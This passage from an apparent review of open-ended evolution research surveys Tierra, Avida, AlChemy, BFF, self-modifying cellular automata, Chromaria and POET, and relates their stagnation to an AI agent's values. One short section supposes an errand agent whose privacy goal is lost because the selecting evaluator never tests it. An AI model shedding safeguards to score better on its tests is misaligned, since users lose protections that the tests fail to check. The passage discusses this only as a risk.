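Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, a world designed by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Echo always fell into class 1 or class 2, and it reached class 2 only when mutation rates were moderate and agents interacted often. Two sets of fossil data, covering 7,111 families of all kinds and 3,358 families of marine animals, fell into class 3, and the researchers suspected that no artificial system of the time did. In 1997 Bedau's group had already applied these statistics to Evita, a system similar to Tierra,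 and had not found the pattern seen in the fossils. But Evita's programs interacted little and had no parasites, so it lacked the part of Tierra that produced the most novelty.

The comparison with fossils is also uneven. Bedau and colleagues did no shadow run for the fossils, because they assumed that any family that left fossils had adaptive value. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. But neither problem explains why Echo's diversity levelled off.

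Standish measured complexity in Tierra directly, in a run of six billion instructions where length gave no advantage. He pitted programs against each other in pairs, then estimated how many of each program's instructions could change without affecting how it behaved towards the others. An instruction added one to the program's complexity if it had to stay exactly as it was, and nothing if it could be anything.

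Standish found no rise in complexity, and it even appears to have fallen. The original program scored about 70. All nine types that first appeared after 2.4 billion instructions scored below 44, including one that was 397 instructions long. This was a single run, and a different definition of behaviour could change the scores, but it shows that programs can become simpler without becoming shorter.

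The MODES measures of Dolson and colleagues count only variants whose descendants are still present some time later, which removes most short-lived mutants without a shadow run. Change is the number of these variants that were absent from the previous snapshot, and novelty is the number that have never appeared before. A population that alternates between two old variants therefore keeps changing but scores zero for novelty. Complexity is the largest number of instructions that matter in any one program, and ecological diversity depends on how many variants coexist and how evenly the population is divided among them.

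In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) followed one population of simulated many-celled organisms through ten distinct body forms. They measured complexity by disabling an organism's instructions one at a time and testing whether the altered version did worse in competition with the original. Novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related, and sometimes moved in different directions. They chose this population out of 40 for its unusual shape, so it may not be typical.

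### Avida and the value of intermediate rewards

Avida, another world of self-copying programs, shows that selection can also build complexity. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave programs energy in proportion to their length, which removed the automatic advantage of being short. They multiplied this energy for any program that performed certain logic functions on pairs of binary numbers.

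The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two binary numbers have the same digit and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only built-in logic operation is NAND, which outputs a 0 only when both digits are 1, and EQU takes at least five NAND operations. Performing EQU multiplied a program's energy by 32, and performing any of eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16.

The original program was 50 instructions long and could perform none of these functions. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The programs in these EQU-only populations tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster.

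In another 360 populations, Lenski and colleagues withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of these, and at least once for every combination of missing rewards. No particular simpler function was necessary, but the populations needed some rewarded steps before EQU.

Programs sometimes acquired harmful mutations on the way to evolving EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps of mutation, 18 of them harmful. The mutation just before it had disabled NAND and more than halved the program's rate of reproduction. When they reversed the earlier mutation, EQU disappeared.

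The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The function evolved because it was rewarded, and it lasted to the end of the experiment because programs that lost it couldn't compete.

But the list of rewards was finite, and each function earned its reward only once in a program's life. A program that performed all nine functions multiplied its energy by about 34 million and had no others left to be rewarded for. In the closely studied population, the winning line performed all nine by step 306 of 344. The experiment didn't test whether novelty would continue, but Standish notes that researchers had long recognised that neither Avida nor Tierra is open-ended.

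### Competing explanations for stagnation

Results from Avida give some support to the earlier explanation that the programs exhaust a fairly simple environment, since adding rewarded tasks led to more complex programs. But the added complexity came from a list of tasks that people wrote, so a longer list might only delay the point where novelty stops.

Running out of possibilities can't be the whole explanation, because some Tierra runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions even though a 22-instruction program was possible. Similarly, the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU never found it in the time they had. In both cases a better program existed, but small steps that each survived selection didn't lead to it. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) lists paths made of such steps among five requirements for open-ended evolution.

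Taylor also blames a lack of interaction. When organisms affect one another, each new adaptation changes what is useful to the rest, so they always have something new to adapt to. Tierra and Avida prevent programs from overwriting each other, which limits how they can interact. Removing this protection is not an easy fix, because it also made long evolution possible. In Core War, an earlier game without this protection, programs could destroy each other's code.

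With mutation turned off in Tierra, Ray started a population with 20 sizes of self-copying program, and only the eight smallest survived. When he repeated the run with a parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. Interaction with the parasite helped preserve existing variety, but Tierra stopped producing novelty despite its parasites. These results suggest that interaction isn't enough for lasting novelty, though it may be necessary.

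Perhaps the runs were too short. Someone who stopped one of Ray's slower runs after a billion instructions would have missed the sudden jump in program length. Longer runs take a lot of computing time, and the simulation by Moreno and colleagues slowed from about 16 updates a second to four as it went on. The worlds may also be too small. Packard and colleagues describe work by Channon on Geb, a world of agents with evolving neural networks. Geb's maximum complexity grew only with the logarithm of the size of the world and the number of neurons allowed, so each doubling of both added about the same amount. No finite run can rule out later novelty, but Ray's smallest programs stayed at their limits however long he ran them.

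Finally, the measures may miss some novelty because researchers must choose which components to count in advance. If the components are genotypes, Tierra's first parasite counts as one more genotype, even though it introduced a new way of life. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that major innovations should also show up in counts of lower-level components, as the rise of multicellular life would in counts of cell types. That seems reasonable for large changes, but small ones could still be missed.

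The best-supported explanation is that the set of rewards is limited and there is a lack of workable paths to better programs, because changing the rewards in experiments changed the outcome. The evidence about interaction is suggestive. Short runs and poor measures make it harder to be sure that a system has permanently stopped producing novelty, but they don't explain why so many systems seem to stop.

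### Values under the same pressures

These programs don't rank outcomes, so they have no values to lose. But an evaluator could affect an agent's goals much as it affected the programs' instructions. Suppose a developer keeps whichever version of the errand agent finishes the most tasks per hour, and checking each goal takes time. If none of the test tasks involves private information, a version that drops the goal of protecting privacy will be faster and do no worse on any of them. The viral RNA lost its coat genes in the same way, since it needed them only outside the tube.

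If the developer instead gives separate credit for speed, accuracy, low cost and privacy, versions that keep all four goals can win, just as programs that kept EQU did. The agent might still stop developing new goals once it had earned all the available credit, and its values would then be fixed without having collapsed.

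## Self-rewriting programs and rules: AlChemy, BFF and cellular automata

In Tierra and Avida, each run began with a program that a person had written, and mutation worked the same way throughout the run. A self-modifying agent could also rewrite the procedure it uses to rewrite itself, which might seem to keep its values from ever settling. Several artificial systems test part of this idea, because the programs or rules that change in them also cause the changes.

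### Functions that act on functions

Walter Fontana and Leo Buss built AlChemy, short for "algorithmic chemistry", in the early 1990s. Its molecules are expressions of the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. The expression λx.E means "take an input, call it x, and return E". The simplest function is the identity, λx.x, which returns its input unchanged. The function λx.λy.y ignores its input and returns λy.y, the identity written with a different letter.

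A run starts with a soup of random expressions. At each step, the simulation picks two, applies the first to the second, simplifies the result, and adds it to the soup. It then deletes a random expression to keep the total constant. There is no separate evaluator. An expression lasts only if these interactions keep producing it.

Suppose a soup contains only the identity, I, and the function that ignores its input, F. Four collisions are possible:

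- I applied to I gives I.
- I applied to F gives F.
- F applied to I gives I.
- F applied to F gives I.

If half the soup is I and half is F, three-quarters of the new expressions are identities. As F becomes rarer, I comes first in more collisions and copies the expression it meets, so the decline of F slows down. Chance eventually removes the last F. After that, every collision produces another identity, so the soup is in an absorbing state.

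The identity, I, takes over because F also produces identities, while F can appear only as a copy of another F. Copying alone would not favor I, which copies F as readily as itself. In a soup of random expressions, the identity has a similar advantage because it is so simple that it is likely to appear early. Fontana and Buss reported that copying functions usually took over.

They then banned copying by having the simulation discard any product that was a copy of either colliding expression. The soups now settled into what Fontana and Buss called organizations, groups of expressions that keep producing one another although none copies itself. In one run, only four expressions remained after about 35,000 collisions. Of the 16 ordered pairs in which these four could collide, four would have made copies, and the other 12 each produced a member of the group.

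In larger organizations, collisions also produce expressions from outside the group, but these disappear because nothing produces them regularly. Fontana and Buss sometimes found two organizations coexisting, joined by "glue" expressions that depended on both. These soups had settled without becoming uniform. But *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021) points out that AlChemy reached each level of organization only after someone intervened, so its complexity may have depended on the ban on copying.

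### What the re-examination found

Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, recompiled the original code and found that the ban on copying wasn't always necessary. They ran 1,000 soups with copying allowed, each for six million collisions, and added 100 random expressions after every million. Many soups ended with only a few kinds of expression, as Fontana and Buss had reported. Others kept tens or hundreds of kinds, and one held steady at about 380 despite the additions.

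These organizations were also hard to destroy. Mathis and colleagues took the final state of 50 soups and replaced part of each with identity functions. Replacing 90 per cent of the expressions caused some soups to collapse, but not most. Even when only one other expression was left, the collapse took a long time. The two-function example suggests that this is because an identity function applied to another expression copies it, which preserves rare expressions too, and an expression applied to an identity function may produce something that is neither of them.

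In many soups, the average length and diversity of the expressions stayed within a narrow range while the expressions kept changing. After a small disturbance, some organizations returned to their original members and others became something different. For some, changing only the random order of collisions produced a different organization.

Mathis and colleagues mixed 455 pairs of organizations that had developed separately. Both survived in about 5 per cent of cases, one displaced the other in 27 per cent, and neither survived in 68 per cent. If value systems behaved like this, merging two stable ones could easily destroy both. The comparison is loose, though, because nothing in AlChemy ranks outcomes the way values do.

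The most important result about collapse came from changing how the simulation generated its first expressions. With a different random generator, soups quickly filled with identity functions even though copying was banned. Other collisions kept producing identities, and when two identities met, the ban discarded the product and left both unchanged. Mathis and colleagues distinguish this inert stability from the stability of an organization whose members keep remaking one another. They suggest that an organization is possible only if there are few routes to inert products. The ban on copying removed one route to collapse, but whether others existed depended on the starting expressions.

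### Random programs that overwrite each other

Programs in BFF rewrite each other, whereas AlChemy's functions produce new functions and leave existing ones intact. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a soup with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or form loops.

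In each round, or epoch, the simulation pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the result as a single program. It then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup. Since the instructions and the data share the same 128 bytes, a running program can change its partner, itself, or the instructions it is about to run. The simulation never adds or deletes programs and doesn't reward any behaviour, but a program that copies itself over its partner still spreads.

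Self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The starting programs can't explain this, because only three in 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues turned off background mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, self-copying programs still took over in about half the runs.

Diversity fell sharply at that point. The researchers gave every byte in the soup a label that travelled with it when a program copied it. The soup started with about eight million labels. In a run without a takeover, the number fell gradually and levelled off at around three million. In a run with one, it dropped suddenly and a few labels came to dominate the soup.

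Their measure of complexity rose at the same moment. It is designed to be low for random noise and high for a soup full of copies of one irregular program, so it detects a takeover well. But it can rise while variety collapses, so a high score isn't evidence of continuing novelty.

In one run, a new family of replicators replaced the original one after zeros spread through the soup. In a similar soup of programs for the Z80 microprocessor, arranged on a grid, several kinds of replicator coexisted until more robust ones displaced them. A soup of programs in the language Forth still contained several competing variants after 20,000 steps. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call the evidence for growing complexity anecdotal, and they didn't test whether new forms kept appearing indefinitely.

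In some languages, no replicators arose. SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, produced none in billions of executions, and the shortest one the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long. A variant with a 25-byte replicator also produced none. Replicators spread well in both languages once added, so the obstacle was producing the first one.

### What later work changed

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Two of those researchers and three others revised this conclusion in a follow-up, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The earlier work had detected replicators only once they dominated a soup. The follow-up tests each program directly by running it with random partners five times in a row and checking that the copies still match.

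With this test, the first replicator in BFF appeared after an average of about five million tested programs. Drawing programs completely at random took about 29 million. When half the bytes were instructions, random drawing needed 450,000. Adding one more useful value, which helped a program line up its two pointers, reduced this to 94,000. Interaction therefore wasn't an especially good way to find replicators, although someone had to choose the distribution of bytes that made random drawing faster.

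Replicators needed interaction to spread, because when programs only mutate separately, a replicator has nothing to overwrite. Knierim and colleagues also blocked interactions that joined separately copied pieces of code into longer ones. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over the soup. So how variants arise and how they spread need separate explanations, and a system that is good at one may be bad at the other.

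Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave the programs in such a soup an external task. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs among 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated it correctly had a 100 per cent chance of being chosen for an interaction, less any penalty for running slowly, while one that failed had a 30 per cent chance. To spread, a chosen program still needed working code for copying itself.

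The early replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do the calculations, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators needed only a few bytes, which left room for other code, and that number recovered and grew. Even without tasks, the compact replicators eventually took over because they tolerated mutation better, but the tasks sped up the change.

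When Cicala and colleagues removed the processor's block-copying instructions, the tasks mattered more. Programs with tasks evolved a more elaborate copying loop, while those without had not completed the change after ten million epochs. An outside demand therefore led to more complex copying machinery. It didn't have to reward better copying directly, because the compact code freed space for something else that was rewarded.

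Populations that worked alone on one difficult polynomial consistently stalled, even when they received credit for partial progress. Progress on the hard tasks became reliable when programs with different tasks occasionally interacted, which let solutions to easy tasks spread and serve as starting points. As in Avida, the number of tasks was finite, so the experiment couldn't show endless novelty.

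These systems don't rewrite everything. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that BFF's interpreter, which determines what each byte does, stays fixed. AlChemy also never changes the rule for applying a function. Similarly, an agent that can edit its value system may always have a fixed part of its design that determines what an edit means.

### Why a closed system must repeat itself

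Cellular automata are simple enough to show exactly what changing a rule can achieve. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, all the cells update at once, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value of 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

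Take three cells in a ring, with this rule: a cell becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two cells is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. From 100, the states run

100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 001 → 101 → 100,

and the cycle then starts again. It lasts six steps, and no fixed rule can produce a longer one. The ring has only eight states, so it has to return to an earlier state within eight steps. Two of those states, 000 and 111, can't be part of a longer cycle, because every cell in them has identical surroundings. All the cells then take the same new value, so the ring stays uniform.

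A ring of w cells has 2ʷ states, so it can run for at most 2ʷ steps before it repeats. Physicists call this limit the Poincaré recurrence time, but the ring can repeat much sooner.

Now suppose that the three-cell ring can change its own rule, and that the new rule depends only on the current rule and the cells. The complete state is now the cells plus the rule, so there are 8 × 256 = 2,048 possible states. Once a state recurs, everything after it recurs too. This must happen within 2,048 steps, compared with eight when the rule was fixed. Adding another rule that changes how the rule changes would raise the limit again, but the system would still eventually repeat.

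### Three ways to change a rule

Adams and colleagues studied what happens when the changing rule also depends on something outside the ring. They divide a system into an "organism", whose rule changes, and an "environment". The organism shows *unbounded evolution* if its sequence of states or rules takes more than 2ʷ steps to repeat, the limit for an isolated organism of the same size. They also require innovation, a sequence of states that no isolated organism with a fixed rule could produce.

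"Unbounded" is a misleading name, because the definition only requires an organism to go longer before repeating than it could alone. A three-cell organism that repeats after nine steps would qualify. If its environment also has three cells and a fixed rule, the whole system has 8 × 256 × 8 = 16,384 possible states and must eventually repeat.

Adams and colleagues compared three mechanisms for changing the organism's rule:

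- Under the *state-dependent* mechanism, the change depends on the organism's cells, its current rule and the environment. The simulation counts how often each three-cell pattern occurs in the organism and in the environment. If a pattern in the organism is at least as common there as in the environment, the simulation reverses the rule's answer for that pattern.
- Under the *externally driven* mechanism, the environment has eight cells, and their values become the organism's next rule. The organism's own state has no influence.
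- Under the *random* mechanism, each of the rule's eight answers has a 50 per cent chance of being reversed at every step.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that showed unbounded evolution.

| Cells in organism | State-dependent, equal-sized environment | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as large | Externally driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
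| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

The externally driven mechanism did best for small organisms, but this advantage disappeared for larger ones. Its eight environmental cells usually start repeating long before their own limit of 256 steps, and the organism's rules repeat with them. That is still long enough to exceed the eight-step limit of a three-cell organism, but rarely the 128-step limit of a seven-cell one. Adams and colleagues found no organisms with eight or more cells that exceeded their limit.

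The state-dependent mechanism worked better for larger organisms when the environment was large. Because the organism's response depends on its history, the same environmental pattern can lead to different changes at different times. The mechanism also works with an environment of any size, because it compares frequencies instead of copying cells one by one. The organism rewrote its rule in the same way in every case, but when the environment was only half the organism's size, none of the sampled runs showed unbounded evolution, at any width.

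These systems were tiny, and the percentages don't rise or fall smoothly, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones. Even with the largest environment, the share of successful runs fell from 28 to 5 per cent as organisms grew. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that rewriting one's own rule isn't enough for success, since the same mechanism failed completely with a small environment.

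### Random changes end in a simple state

The random mechanism shows how values could collapse even if the rule behind them never stopped changing. Every run ended with the organism switching between all 0s and all 1s. A uniform ring stays uniform under a changing rule, just as it does under a fixed one, so once the organism reaches either state, it can only stay there or switch to the other.

With three cells, three-quarters of starting states lie outside the trap. A ring in one of these states, such as 100, contains three different patterns. A random rule gives all three the same answer a quarter of the time, which puts the ring in the trap, so the ring has a 75 per cent chance of staying out at each step. Including the starting state, the chance of remaining outside after eight steps is 0.75⁹, or 7.5 per cent, close to the 7.42 per cent that Adams and colleagues measured.

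López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, also found that networks with randomly changing rules did consistently badly. They simulated networks of 100 on-off units for a million steps and scored each one by how much time it spent in several different long cycles. Ordinary networks settled into one cycle and scored close to zero. Some mechanisms that changed behaviour according to context did much better.

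But the best mechanism depended on the network. Occasional switching between whole sets of rules worked well when all the units updated together and had few connections, but its score fell almost to zero when the units updated at irregular times and some had many more connections than others. The score also rises when a network keeps returning to several existing patterns, so it measures rich but bounded wandering more than open-endedness.

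### What cannot be predicted

A finite automaton is predictable in principle, because anyone can run it until it repeats. This isn't true of systems with infinitely many possible states. A question is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, connect this to open-endedness. They begin with a limit on what a closed deterministic system can produce. Anyone who knows its rule S, its starting state M₀ and the number of steps t can calculate its current state Mₜ. If K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest description, then

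K(Mₜ) ≤ K(S) + K(M₀) + K(t) + a constant.

The rule and the starting state don't change, so only the description of t can grow. Writing one million takes 20 binary digits, so a closed agent that revises its values by a fixed procedure can add only about 20 digits of algorithmic complexity in a million revisions, plus a small allowance. That is little more than it takes to specify one of the errand agent's 176,851 possible lists of weights. The limit still applies if the agent rewrites its revision procedure, because the original agent determines every later rewrite.

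However, algorithmic complexity isn't a good measure of interesting novelty, because a program that lists every binary string in order reaches ever higher levels of it. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore define *strong* open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls back very far. They use complexity measures that, unlike algorithmic complexity, give random strings low scores. They prove that a computable system can do this only if its behaviour is undecidable, so no general method could predict when the system would reach its complex states.

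Undecidability is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will stay interesting. In AlChemy, no program can determine in general whether a lambda expression will ever finish simplifying, so the simulation has to stop after a set number of attempts. AlChemy soups can still fill up with identity functions. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to finite machines, including the networks that López-Díaz and colleagues simulated. They more cautiously call their mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent".

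### Goals confined to a fixed space

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to goals. An agent's purpose determines which signals are relevant to it. If more relevant experience never makes the agent worse at pursuing its purpose, and its performance has an upper limit, then its performance must level off. Extra computing power can't raise the limit, because the limit depends on which signals the agent takes into account.

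Changing its purpose helps the agent only for a while if every new purpose is a combination of a fixed set of old ones. Suppose the errand agent's four goals each sort signals into relevant and irrelevant. Together they divide all signals into at most 2⁴ = 16 groups. Joining the goals with "and", "or" and "not" can select any set of these groups, which gives at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 purposes. If each new purpose has to bring in signals that no earlier one covered, the agent can change purpose at most 16 times.

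Hegelich and colleagues say that adjusting the weights on a fixed list of values doesn't escape this limit, because it only changes which existing values are active. They propose that the agent extend the language in which it states its goals, so that it can express distinctions that no combination of the old terms could. They haven't tested this in a working agent. They also accept that a finite agent with a fixed design remains bounded, and that connecting a finite number of such agents doesn't remove the bound.

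The argument is convincing about what an agent pays attention to, but less so about what it values. Two agents can find the same signals relevant but want opposite things, as when one looks for the lowest price and the other for the highest. Each could change its mind without noticing any new kind of signal. An agent that runs out of new purposes might also be left with a complicated one, so saturation doesn't have to mean collapse into a simple fixed point.

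New goals can also be plentiful without being interesting. In *PEPA* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that reviews its memories each day, writes new goals and adjusts its own reward function. The user writes the robot's personality, which guides every new goal. They argue that the robot meets the standard for open-ended evolution if it generates an endless sequence of different goals and never repeats the resulting behaviour. A robot that walked one step further each day on an endless road would meet that condition.

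In *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution*, Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish between producing new states and producing new rules. It is easy to explain why counting upwards always produces a new state, but much less clear how a system keeps producing new rules from within. In machine learning, training changes the model, but people usually choose the training method.

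### Whether the limits matter in a huge space

A limit that takes longer than the age of the universe to reach has no practical effect. A value system stored in 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible states. An agent that had revised it a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have visited less than a thousandth of them. López-Díaz and colleagues similarly describe life on Earth as finite but "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales.

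The recurrence limit is only an upper bound, though. If the agent's rule sent each state to a randomly chosen state, it would typically return to an earlier state after about 1.25 times the square root of the number of states. For 100 binary digits and a billion revisions a second, that takes about 16 days. With 1,000 digits, even this typical time would be far longer than the age of the universe, so the designer of a large agent shouldn't need to worry about it running out of states.

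However, many AlChemy soups ended up with one or a few kinds of expression, even though the space of lambda expressions is infinite. Replicators also took over the BFF soups, which had a vast number of possible states. These systems lost variety because they moved towards an attractor, and making the space larger doesn't remove the attractor. A larger space might even contain more routes to it, as AlChemy's second random generator suggests.

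The limit on algorithmic complexity doesn't weaken in a larger space either, because it depends on the number of steps. But it may be less restrictive than it sounds. Even though its starting code determines everything it does, a closed agent could surprise its observers for a very long time, as a short program that prints the digits of π can.

The limit on goals depends on how rich the original set is. Four yes-or-no goals allow at most 16 expansions, but 30 would allow about a billion. An agent that writes its goals in ordinary language has far more to combine, so it is unlikely to run out of combinations. It could still stop changing because it keeps choosing the same few goals, or because its new wordings lead to the same behaviour as the old ones.

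### Coupling and content

The errand agent would gain little from being allowed to rewrite its rewriting rule if it received nothing from outside. It might circle through many value systems, or it might reach a rule that reproduces itself and stay there. But if each new task brings ten bits of information that the agent couldn't have predicted, a million tasks could add as many as ten million bits to its values, compared with about 20 if it received nothing from outside.

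But outside input doesn't necessarily improve the results. The random mechanism of Adams and colleagues received new input at every step and still ended up flickering between two states. That input had no connection to what the organism was doing. Results were better when the input had a particular role. In the automata, the environment and the organism's own state together changed the organism's rule. In the Z80 soup, the tasks affected which programs got a chance to copy themselves.

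For values, the difference would lie in how the agent uses what it learns from its tasks. Suppose the errand agent discovers that customers mind late medicine much more than late books. If it can add a distinction between kinds of lateness to its values, they can become more detailed as it works. If it can only adjust its four weights, such as the one on speed, most of that detail is lost.

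## Chromaria and POET: which conditions keep novelty going

An evolving system needs more than outside input to keep producing novelty. Artificial life researchers have tried to list the other conditions, and some have built worlds in which they can remove one and see whether evolution stalls.

### Two lists of conditions

Taylor argues that five requirements are necessary and together sufficient:

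- individuals that survive long enough to reproduce reliably
- a medium with room for a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions
- individuals that can produce offspring more complex than themselves
- small mutations that lead from one workable individual to others
- a continuing drive to change

The drive comes from selection pressures that keep changing, as they do when organisms continually adapt to one another. Taylor notes that some kinds of drive produce change without increasing complexity.

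Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose four conditions as necessary and leave open whether they are sufficient:

- Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and it must not be trivial.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
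- The way the system represents individuals must not limit their size or complexity.

A minimal criterion is a pass mark, and every individual that meets it can reproduce. On Earth, an organism meets the criterion by surviving long enough to copy itself. Most artificial evolution instead uses a fitness function, a formula that scores individuals and ranks them against each other. An odd variant that scores slightly worse than its rivals may then die out, even if its descendants would have led to something new.

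Both lists include room to grow and surroundings that evolution itself keeps changing. But Taylor expects the drive to come from selection, often through competition for limited resources, while Soros and Stanley deliberately leave competition out. Cisneros (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, presents both alongside an earlier list by Maley and observes that researchers keep having to refine such conditions as new evidence appears.

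### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley built a world, Chromaria, to test their list. Each creature is a coloured shape that views the ground through a 10-by-10 grid of sensors and steers with a neural network. It gets one attempt to "plant" itself, which succeeds only if its colours resemble those under its sensors. A creature that succeeds stays there as part of the ground and joins a queue of up to 100 parents. Each parent gets a turn to reproduce, so the creatures don't compete.

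To judge the match, the simulation sorts the pixels into eight colours and compares each colour's share of the body with its share of the sensor view. The differences must add up to less than 1. For example, a creature that is half red and half blue fails on solid red ground, where the differences add up to 1, but succeeds on ground that is three-quarters red and one-quarter blue, where they add up to 0.5.

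At first, creatures can plant only near the world's coloured border. But the match needn't be exact, so an offspring can differ a little from the ground it plants on. Its body then becomes new ground, which gives others new ways to meet the criterion.

Soros and Stanley removed that condition by preventing the creatures from sensing each other. In each of two worlds, they compared five normal runs with five restricted runs, all lasting 50,000 reproductions. The population spread into new places and colours in every normal run and in none of the restricted ones. The creatures' paths also varied more in the normal runs, 3.4 times as much in one world and 2.5 times as much in the other.

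The result supports the condition, but creatures that can't see each other have less information to steer by, which could account for some of the lost variety in their paths. The runs were also too short to show whether novelty would have continued.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, tested the effect of the pass mark in 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions. They made the required colour match stricter or looser, and in ten runs they gave every creature an offspring regardless of what it did. They measured variety by dividing the possible body colours into 216 groups and counting how many groups the creatures reached.

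| Criterion | Colour differences must total less than | Colour groups reached (average) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.4 | 51 | Very little change |
| Moderate | 1 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| Forgiving | 2 | 216 | Widest variety of behaviour |
| None | No limit | 216 | Chaos, then stagnation |

Without a criterion, the breeding population eventually lost the ability to attempt to plant. No new bodies were added to the ground, so the world stopped changing, and many creatures crashed into walls. Nothing removed creatures with a broken planting routine, and mutations presumably break such a routine far more often than they repair it. Random change therefore made behaviour simpler, even though body colours had spread across all 216 groups.

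A very weak criterion was enough to prevent this. The colour shares of the creature and of the ground each add up to 1, so the differences between them can never total more than 2. The forgiving limit therefore rejected only creatures that shared no colour with the ground. But creatures still had to move away from their birthplace and ask to plant, and they kept the ability to do both.

More variety in the world didn't always lead to more elaborate behaviour. In the moderate runs, the ground became so colourful that creatures found it harder to use the colours as signals. Some ignored them, moved in a smooth arc and planted when their compass reached a certain heading.

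### Rewarding novelty directly

Soros and Stanley found the first creature for each world with novelty search, a method that scores an individual only by how much its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour. Lehman and Stanley (2011) report in *Abandoning Objectives* that novelty search did significantly better on maze and walking tasks than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. An objective can mislead the search because a robot that earns points for being near the exit may stay in a dead end right beside it. If it earned points for reaching new places instead, it would have to leave.

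Rewarding novelty can produce it, but doesn't make it worth having. Novelty search can solve an enclosed maze because there are a limited number of places to go, including the exit. Soros and colleagues recount that when robots could leave the maze, the search kept finding new ways to wander around outside instead of solving it. The remedy was to add a minimal criterion, such as staying inside the maze.

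Research on creativity makes the same distinction. In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) describe a standard definition of a creative product as both novel and valuable, and note that its value depends on who is judging. A novelty score doesn't measure value. If the errand agent were rewarded for new goals, it could decide to deliver parcels in alphabetical order one week and in reverse order the next, even if neither order was more useful.

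The search is also limited by how it measures difference. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, used a program to explore Flow-Lenia, a cellular automaton in which patterns with different rules share a grid. The program picks target values for a combination of measurements, such as evolutionary activity, then alters the settings of the past simulation that came closest. It found a much wider range of results than random search did. But people chose the measurements, so the program can't search for kinds of difference that they left out.

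### POET: problems that evolve with their solvers

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, combines a reward for novelty with a minimal criterion, and applies both to problems instead of solvers. Each problem is an obstacle course, paired with a simulated two-legged walker that a neural network controls. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, describe a loop with four steps:

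1. **Create.** POET makes altered copies of courses whose walkers are doing well.
2. **Filter.** It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, then keeps the most novel of the rest. Once there are 40 active courses, each addition sends the oldest to an archive.
3. **Train.** It improves each walker on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** It tries copies of walkers on other courses. If a copy does better than the walker already there, it takes over.

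Transfer means that a skill learned on one course can help on another. To test whether these detours mattered, Wang and colleagues took 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs and trained new walkers directly on each, using as much computing as POET had. Direct training worked on many early courses but did much worse than POET on the later ones. Starting with flat ground and gradually raising the obstacles also did much worse on the later courses. Novelty was useful here because it led to skills that direct training missed.

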